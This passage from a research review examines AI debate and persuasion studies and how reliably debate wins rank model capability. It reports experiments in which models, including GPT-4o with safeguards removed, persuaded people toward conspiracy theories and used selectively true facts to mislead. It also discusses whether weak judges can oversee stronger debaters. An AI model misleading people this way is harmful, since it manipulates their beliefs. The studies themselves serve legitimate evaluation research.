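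Robinson and colleagues conclude that these models can argue fluently without arguing soundly. But by the formal rules, all nine models placed in the top 14 of 22, with an average place of 8, compared with about 14 for the students.

The two rankings ordered 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters differently, or 38 percent. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half. With so few debaters, even this limited agreement could be due to chance (p is about 0.12 by the usual test for rank correlation). Good argument and perceived persuasiveness probably have something in common, so the weak agreement may mostly reflect noise in the rankings. The students appeared in the formal debates only 60 times in total, fewer than five times each, and the top-ranked version of Mistral Medium never debated a person.

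The crowd also saw different material, so the two rankings could disagree even if the crowd were excellent at recognising sound arguments. For example, a debater could look persuasive in four turns and concede in the twentieth.

### Is giving up a fair test of arguing well?

A concession may depend on the other side's willingness to concede as well as on the strength of the argument. If Paul had refused to withdraw his claim, Olga would not have won, even with the same arguments. Prakken's rules also don't require a good reason for conceding. Paul withdrew his claim that his car was safe after Olga said its top speed was high, which does not prove that a car is unsafe.

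This is a serious problem with models because each model in PERSUASIO judged for itself whether it had conceded. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn. A model trained to be agreeable would get a poor rating even if it argued well, and one that never conceded could not lose. Carro and colleagues told their debaters not to concede or abandon their assigned statement. If the debaters obeyed, all of those debates would be draws under the PERSUASIO rules.

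The platform must also recognise when a person concedes. GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the students' debates as one of six kinds of move. In a test on 60 sentences, its average F1 score was only about 0.6. Much of the confusion was between two kinds of question that don't affect who wins, but the score stayed below 0.8 even when the researchers left those questions out.

Some formal games do not depend on a player's willingness to concede. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes one in which the first player can force a win if, and only if, the main argument belongs to a set called the grounded extension. This set starts with every argument that nothing attacks. It then grows to include any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set, until there are no more to add. A winning strategy in this game shows that the argument can be defended. But the guarantee assumes perfect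 play and a fixed set of arguments, so it doesn't apply to a debater who overlooks a good reply.

The result of this kind of check also depends on where the debate stops. Suppose X makes a claim, Y attacks it, and X attacks Y's attack. X's claim now stands because the only attack on it has been refuted. If Y then attacks X's latest reply, the claim falls. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) states the rule that whoever has the last word in such a chain wins. With a fixed number of turns, the last speaker could therefore win with any reply that counts as an attack.

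Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, replace the choice between standing and fallen with a score. A judge model estimates how strongly each argument attacks each other one, and a formula combines the estimates:

strength of an argument = (1 + 0.6 × total strength of its defenders) / (1 + total strength of its attackers)

Each attacker or defender counts in proportion to how strongly it attacks or defends the argument. An argument defends another by attacking its attacker. For example, suppose B attacks A and C attacks B, with all attacks and defenses at full strength. Nothing attacks C, so its strength is 1. B's strength is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. B attacks A and C defends it, so A's strength is 1.6 / 1.5, or about 1.07. Without C, A's strength would be 0.5.

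With these settings, A scores slightly higher than C, which nobody challenged. It is a matter of judgement whether an argument that survived an attack is better than one that was never attacked, and the formula builds in one answer.

The method makes judge models agree more with each other. When six models ranked the arguments in a debate directly, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.31 to 0.34. When the formula produced the rankings from the models' separate estimates, the average correlation was about 0.62. But the scores did not correlate with human ratings of how convincing the arguments were, and Misra and colleagues state that the scores measure neither truth nor persuasion.

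Formal checks can show whether a debater answered the other side's points, which an audience may not notice. But an argument can go unrefuted because it is true or because the opponent missed the evidence against it. If X had overlooked the passage in which Ilse reports the ore by radio, Y's false explanation of why she switched off the beacon might have gone unrefuted.

### When one model argues for both true and false claims

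None of these three outcomes shows whether truth helps a persuader. To test that, researchers need to have the same model argue for both true and false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91 percent of the theories as false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

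The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued for, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

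Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was not consistently more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when promoting them. Adding the instruction reduced the effect of promoting them by roughly two-thirds and left its arguments against them about as effective.

Part of this fall occurred because the model did not always argue its assigned side. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory while being accurate, it did not try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, the gap between the two directions was 3.1 points, about half the gap in the table. The rest of the advantage therefore came from the model making weaker arguments when it had to be accurate.

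GPT-5.2, another model in the study, behaved much like this without the instruction. It rarely agreed to promote a theory, and when it was assigned to raise belief, belief fell by 14.0 points on average. In a persuasion test that averages over both sides, such a model would look like a weak persuader, even though it was refusing to mislead people. Readers can interpret a rating only if researchers also report how often the model argued its assigned side.

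Accuracy did not fully protect listeners either. Promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the first three experiments. The model could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, as Y did with the genuine line about the ridge.

Whether truth had an advantage also depended on which outcome was measured. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Counting only large changes would therefore have shown an advantage for truth. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it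 fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points.

### Three ways to calculate the advantage of truth

The quiz study by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89 percent of the time when it steered them towards correct answers and 46 percent of the time when it steered them towards incorrect ones. But a control group that took the quiz alone was right 70.2 percent of the time, so the results can be adjusted for what people already knew.

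| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the correct answer | Accuracy when arguing for the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points from the baseline of 70.2 percent when it argued for the truth, and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it argued against the truth. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 8 points in each direction. By this measure, arguing for the truth had no advantage. If we instead compare how often people followed Claude with the same baseline, the difference is 18 points for true answers and 16 for false ones, which is still close to equal.

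However, a persuader arguing for the correct answer can win over only the 29.8 percent of people who would have been wrong alone. Claude's net gain of 12.2 points is 41 percent of that group. When it argued for false answers, its gain of 15.1 points was only 22 percent of the people who would have been right. By this measure, arguing for the correct answer was again more effective, but this isn't decisive either, because people with wrong answers may have been less sure of them and so easier to persuade.

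Costello and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing theories that participants were unsure about. Participants' average belief in the first experiment was 55 out of 100, so it could rise or fall by similar amounts. The null result is therefore better evidence about persuasion than the large difference in the quiz study, though it covers only conspiracy theories.

The quiz study suggests one way that truth could gain an advantage over time. Claude's success in arguing for false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with true answers did not fall significantly. People who remained at least 80 percent confident of the correct answer after Claude argued against it followed Claude 61 percent of the time afterwards, down from 73 percent before. A test with only one conversation per person would not detect this effect.

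### One persuader or two opposed debaters

Tests with a single persuader measure how far a listener's opinion moves, while debates measure which of two persuaders does better against the other. If X and Y can each move a listener 12 points alone, a listener who hears them argue opposite sides may not move at all. Even if X can move people 15 points alone and Y only 10, Y could win every debate by exposing errors in X's arguments that listeners don't notice on their own. Scores from one-sided tests therefore can't be converted into win rates or Elo ratings.

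An opponent also changes which methods work, because leaving out inconvenient facts is riskier when someone else can bring them up. In consultancy, where only one side argues and the judge can't see the text, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

Judges in both debate and consultancy are also protected by knowing that they are listening to an advocate. Arnesen and colleagues warned their consultancy judge that the consultant might lie. Users of an ordinary chatbot may get no such warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), based on 1,500 conversations, found that telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Part of the difference between one-sided tests and debates may therefore come from what listeners know about the speaker, rather than from rebuttal.

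The corrections in Costello and colleagues' study suggest what an opponent could achieve. After GPT-4o with its safeguards removed had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and another copy of the model refuted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Both copies were the same model, so greater ability does not explain the second copy's success. But the second copy had advantages that a debater in an ordinary debate lacks. It spoke last, had no opponent, and addressed people who already knew that the first copy had deceived them.

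## Can debate wins rank models by capability?

Exam-style tests of language models become less useful over time, because models approach full marks or learn the questions in training and repeat the answers. Debate has no top score, since a model can always face a stronger opponent, and a memorised answer should be little help against an opponent who challenges it. Some researchers have therefore proposed using debate wins to rank models by capability. This works only if wins depend mainly on a model's knowledge and reasoning, and not on its ability to please the judge.

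### Exam questions turned into debates

Cao and Zhao drew 50 random questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, and removed the wrong options. They gave the official answer to one model, "Pro", to defend. They told the other model, "Con", that the system had rejected this answer as incorrect, so it had to propose and defend a different one. GPT-4o judged the debates without knowing which answer was official. After two rounds, it could name a winner or ask for more rounds, up to five in total. If it still hadn't chosen a winner, Pro won.

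Eleven models, since surpassed by newer ones, debated each other on 50 questions. Each pair debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. The 55 pairings produced 5,500 debates, and each model took part in 1,000 of them. The models also answered the same questions as an ordinary exam.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam rank | Debate win rate | Debate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 1 | 71.8% | 2 |
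| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 2 | 75.9% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 3 | 58.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 4 | 63.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 5 | 56.4% | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 6 | 62.1% | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 7 | 38.5% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 8 | 34.8% | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 9 | 26.3% | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 10 | 39.5% | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 11 | 23.0% | 11 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The squared differences between the ranks in the table add up to 24, so for 11 models:

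rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 24) / (11 × (11² − 1)) = 0.89

With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.97.

### Most of the agreement comes from large gaps in ability

The same six models lead both the exam and debate rankings. A test that only separated these six from the other five, ordering the models at random within each group, would still have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the exam. The correlation between exam and debate is 0.66 within the top six and 0.40 within the bottom five, though groups this small are too few for reliable figures. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B is clear without 5,500 debates. These results offer the least support for ranking models of similar ability, where a ranking is most useful.

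Some of the disagreement may come from the exam having only 50 questions. Each is worth two percentage points, and GPT-4o ranks above Mistral Large by a single question. The debates could therefore be a better measure than the correlation suggests. But they use the same 50 questions, so adding opponents does not test knowledge of more subjects.

Cao and Zhao repeated the tournament with five open models on 448 graduate-level science questions and again found a consistent ranking. Llama 4 Scout won between 78 and 87 percent of its debates against each opponent, and it was also the judge. It may have deserved to win, but a preference for its own writing could have added to its lead.

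Where the exam and debate rankings differ, Cao and Zhao credit the debates with capturing deeper reasoning. For example, they attribute Claude 3.5 Haiku's rise of two places to better argumentation. But if agreement with the exam confirms that debates measure reasoning, and disagreement shows that they measure it better than the exam does, no result could count against the debates. Mixtral 8×7B rose three places, overtaking a larger model from the same developer despite a much lower exam score. Exam scores and debate wins alone can't show whether Mixtral reasons better than its exam score suggests or writes in a way that GPT-4o likes.

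### Training a model on the exam questions

Cao and Zhao also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 questions. Its exam accuracy rose from 50 to 82 percent, which would have put it first, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its debate results hardly changed.

| Debater and opponent | Win rate as Pro | Win rate as Con | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| Trained Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 6% | 16% |
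| Trained Llama against original Llama | 48% | 44% | 46% |

They conclude that the trained model debated worse, but the differences are too small to show that. Each pairing had 50 debates per side, so the drop from 17 to 16 percent is one debate, and the drop from 12 to 6 percent is three. Two equally good debaters could easily produce a 46 percent win rate over 100 debates. It is safer to conclude that a gain of 32 percentage points on the exam brought no visible gain in debate. This gives debate an advantage over the exam for anyone worried that developers train on test questions.

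The advantage comes partly from the rules. Pro receives the official answer and Con has to argue against it, so memorising the answer helps neither side much. For the same reason, a model gets no direct credit for finding the answer, which is usually what people want it to do. The debates test whether it can explain and defend a supplied answer, or argue for a different one.

Training on the questions may also have made the model worse at writing arguments, which would have hidden any benefit from what it learned. Comparing it with a second model trained the same way on different questions would help separate the two effects.

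### Does rhetoric fail on hard questions?

Each model argues Con in half of its debates, where it wins by convincing the judge of an answer other than the official one. Building a plausible wrong answer and exposing one both take knowledge, but only exposing one helps the judge.

Cao and Zhao acknowledge that debates may reward persuasiveness over correctness. They argue that this risk shrinks as questions get harder, because rhetoric without substance stops working in fields such as mathematics, physics and medicine. They cite their overall results, in which judges favoured the models that reason better and the debate ranking resembled the exam ranking.

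Individual pairings suggest the opposite. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10 percent of the debates. Cao and Zhao cite this as proof that debates reveal true competence, but it also means that the judge accepted DeepSeek V3's alternative to the official answer in the other 90 percent. Errors in the answer key might explain a few of these verdicts, though hardly most of them.

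The results for the original Llama 3.1 8B allow a fuller calculation. It won 22 percent of its debates against DeepSeek V3 on the correct side and 12 percent on the incorrect side, so:

judge accuracy = (0.22 + 1 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.55

GPT-4o had answered 72 percent of the same questions correctly in the exam. As a judge, it was accurate only 55 percent of the time, well below the 67 percent maximum possible in such a lopsided match. DeepSeek V3 was clearly the more capable model, but its wins were still poor evidence for the answers it defended.

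The judge's instructions may have contributed to the ranking. The prompt told GPT-4o that it did not need to determine the correct answer, only which debater had argued more convincingly. A judge that follows this instruction will set aside what it knows about the subject. The ranking might have been different if Cao and Zhao had asked which answer was true.

Confident arguments can also mislead a judge on technical questions. Elasky and Nakasako found a large effect on coding tasks where two GPT-5 debaters each proposed a solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent after consultancy. They suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In Cao and Zhao's debates, one side always has the official answer, so the judge can't make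 this mistake. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that empty arguments become less persuasive on technical problems.

### Seven judges, one ranking

Cao and Zhao ran a smaller tournament seven times with different judge models to see whether the ranking depended on the judge. Each of the four competing models took part in 300 debates per tournament. The table shows their win rates with three of the judges.

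| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 42% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Six of the seven judges ranked the models in the same order, including the Llama model that had trained on the questions. None of them seems to have favoured itself much. GPT-4o mini won 192 debates when it judged itself and 191 when GPT-4o judged.

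Mistral 7B was the exception because it did not give its verdicts in the required format. The software kept awarding the win to Pro by default, so every debater won about half of its debates. Pro always defends the official answer, so judge accuracy in this tournament must have been close to 100 percent, even though the judge decided almost nothing. A default win should never count as a verdict. The default probably mattered little in the main tournament, where the 5,500 debates lasted only about two rounds on average.

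Cao and Zhao take the agreement between judges as a sign that weak judges could rank even superintelligent models. Their weaker judges ranked the debaters in the same order, but with much smaller gaps. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, Mistral Large beat GPT-4o mini by only five wins, which could be chance. The debaters also differed widely in ability, which makes them much easier to rank than two models that both reason far beyond what the judge can follow.

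### A ranking that matched people's votes

In the 2024 debates in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, nine models argued about 25 open questions with no answer key, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. GPT-4 judged. Each pair debated every topic twice, with the roles reversed, and a model had to win both debates to win the topic, so there were many draws. For example, Llama 2 70B beat the much smaller Llama 2 7B on nine topics and drew the other 16.

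The researchers compared their ranking with Arena's, which is based on people's votes. The two rankings ordered 33 of the 36 pairs of models the same way. Three students also judged 50 debates between two of the Llama models and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81 percent of the time.

This is a good result for a cheap forecast of which models people will prefer. It is weaker evidence about capability, because Arena also records preferences. If voters and GPT-4 both favored clear, confident writing, the rankings would agree even if neither tracked accuracy. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict, its most common answer was clarity or coherence.

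The researchers largely accept this, noting that Arena's users may choose a reply that seems more factual over one that is more factual. They argue that persuasiveness is the key quality people look for in a chatbot. On that view, the ranking measures what it should, but someone choosing a model to check drug interactions would want a different ranking.

Giving all the models identical rules does not solve the problem, as the earlier example of a long-winded debater showed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing how easily attackers can make AI systems misbehave, points out that using the same procedure for every system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

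### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements for construct validity. Scores should agree with other measures of the same trait, especially ones that use a different method (convergent validity). They should agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity), so a test can fail because its scores correlate too highly with those measures.

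Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence, which had parts on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states. These three parts had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other, lower than their average correlation of 0.33 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of task. There was therefore little reason to think that they measured social intelligence as a separate trait.

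Campbell and Fiske also stress that every score reflects both a trait and a method. When people rated teachers, their ratings of intelligence and voice quality had a correlation of 0.63. That is much too high to reflect a real link between the two traits, so a good overall impression probably raised both ratings. A debate score likewise reflects both whatever ability the model has and the effect of arguing in front of a particular judge.

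By these standards, the agreement between Cao and Zhao's judges is evidence of reliability, which means getting similar results when repeating a measurement in a similar way. The correlation of 0.89 is more valuable because an exam marked against an answer key is a very different method from a debate, so the correlation is evidence of convergent validity. The study has no separate measure of how persuasive the same 11 models are, so it provides no evidence of discriminant validity. The PERSUASIO results, in which the crowd's favourite debater came 13th under formal rules, give reason not to assume that such measures would agree.

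Tests of AI capabilities often have trouble with this second requirement. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. If that also holds for debates, a debate ranking that matches a reasoning test will match a knowledge test about as well, so the match can't show which ability the debates measure. One general ability could explain all three rankings, and Desai and colleagues did not rule this out.

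They also found that benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests were more likely to rank models similarly if they shared the use of a model judge than if they tested the same concept. When they sorted the scoring methods more finely, testing the same concept also predicted similar rankings, but still less well than sharing a method did. Two debate benchmarks that both rely on model judges could therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the debaters' capability.

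A single benchmark can also measure something other than its name suggests. In one question from a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

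### Separating accuracy from persuasiveness

Suppose researchers score many models on debate wins, exam accuracy, and persuasiveness, which they measure in a separate test where each model tries to change people's opinions. All the figures here are invented.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Debate wins and exam accuracy | 0.80 |
| Debate wins and persuasiveness | 0.90 |
| Exam accuracy and persuasiveness | 0.75 |

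The correlation of 0.80 looks like good evidence that debates measure capability. But models that do well on exams also tend to be persuasive, so part of it may be indirect. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures agree among models that are equal on a third. For debate wins (D) and accuracy (A), with persuasiveness (P) held fixed, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r(DA) − r(DP) × r(AP)) / √((1 − r(DP)²) × (1 − r(AP)²))

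= (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.75) / √(0.19 × 0.4375) = 0.43

Holding accuracy fixed instead gives the partial correlation between debate wins and persuasiveness:

(0.90 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √(0.36 × 0.4375) = 0.76

Among equally persuasive models, the more accurate ones win somewhat more debates, but the gap is much larger between models that are equally accurate and differ in persuasiveness. Persuasiveness alone accounts for 81 percent of the variation in debate wins, and adding accuracy raises this only to about 85 percent. Calling a ranking by debate wins a capability ranking would therefore be misleading, even though its correlation with the exam is 0.80.

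The calculation needs many models. With 11, a partial correlation of 0.43 could plausibly reflect a true value from −0.27 to 0.84, so it would not even show that accuracy matters. Ruling out zero would take about 22 models, and more if many were variants of one another.

If the persuasion test is noisy, holding its score fixed doesn't hold persuasiveness fixed, and some of the effect of persuasiveness is wrongly attributed to accuracy. Suppose the persuasion test has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that scores from two runs would have a correlation of 0.9. Correcting for this lowers the partial correlation between debate wins and accuracy from 0.43 to 0.26. A noisy exam would instead make accuracy look less important than it is.

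One can also object to holding persuasiveness fixed at all, since a model may be persuasive because it is capable, as when it finds the one passage that settles a dispute. Holding persuasiveness fixed then removes some of what the debate should reward. In that case, the partial correlation of 0.43 would understate how well debate wins track capability, and the plain correlation of 0.80 would overstate it.

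One way to narrow the gap is to use a persuasion test in which knowledge helps less. Models could argue about matters of taste, or defend both true and false claims to listeners who can't check either. If debate wins closely followed scores on such a test, even among equally accurate models, it would be hard to argue that the test measured only capability.

### What a capability claim needs to report

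Most benchmarks come with less evidence than this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53 percent offered some evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI, also identifies reporting as a weak point. A few additional results would rule out many of the alternative explanations for debate rankings.

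When questions have an answer key, researchers should report win rates separately for the correct and incorrect sides. Cao and Zhao did this, which revealed their judge's poor accuracy in the DeepSeek V3 debates. On open questions, no side is known to be correct, but researchers can still report how often each position won, regardless of who defended it. If one position nearly always wins, debates on that topic provide little evidence about the debaters.

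Researchers also need a baseline for how the judge performs without debate, on the same questions and with the same two answers as in the debates. Elasky and colleagues had the judge try to solve each problem itself to see how hard the task was for it.

The ranking should also hold with judges that played no part in choosing prompts, selecting arguments or training the debaters, and these judges should come from more than one model family. In the grade-school maths debates described earlier, *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself as a debater, and Llama 2 7B with its larger relative, Llama 2 13B. The debater that won most often would therefore have depended on which of these two models was the judge.

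Length is easier to control. Researchers can set a word limit, or at least report how much each debater wrote and whether the longer side tended to win. Cao and Zhao's prompts set no limit, so a preference for long answers may have contributed to their ranking. A strict limit can leave too little room for a careful argument, so researchers could run the debates with two limits to see whether the order of the models changes.

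A capability claim needs both cross-play, to compare the models, and self-play, to show whether the judge can find the right answer when the debaters are evenly matched.

A hypothetical example shows how such checks can change a claim. Suppose X beats Y in 70 percent of 200 debates, a lead of 147 Elo points. With a new judge from another family, X wins 64 percent and leads by 100 points. When both debaters also have the same word limit, X wins 58 percent and leads by 56 points. With 200 debates, the true win rate under these last conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 65 percent. X is still probably the better debater, but more than half of its original lead came from the first judge's preferences and from writing more. If X and Y also got the same score on an exam, there would be little reason to call X the more capable model.
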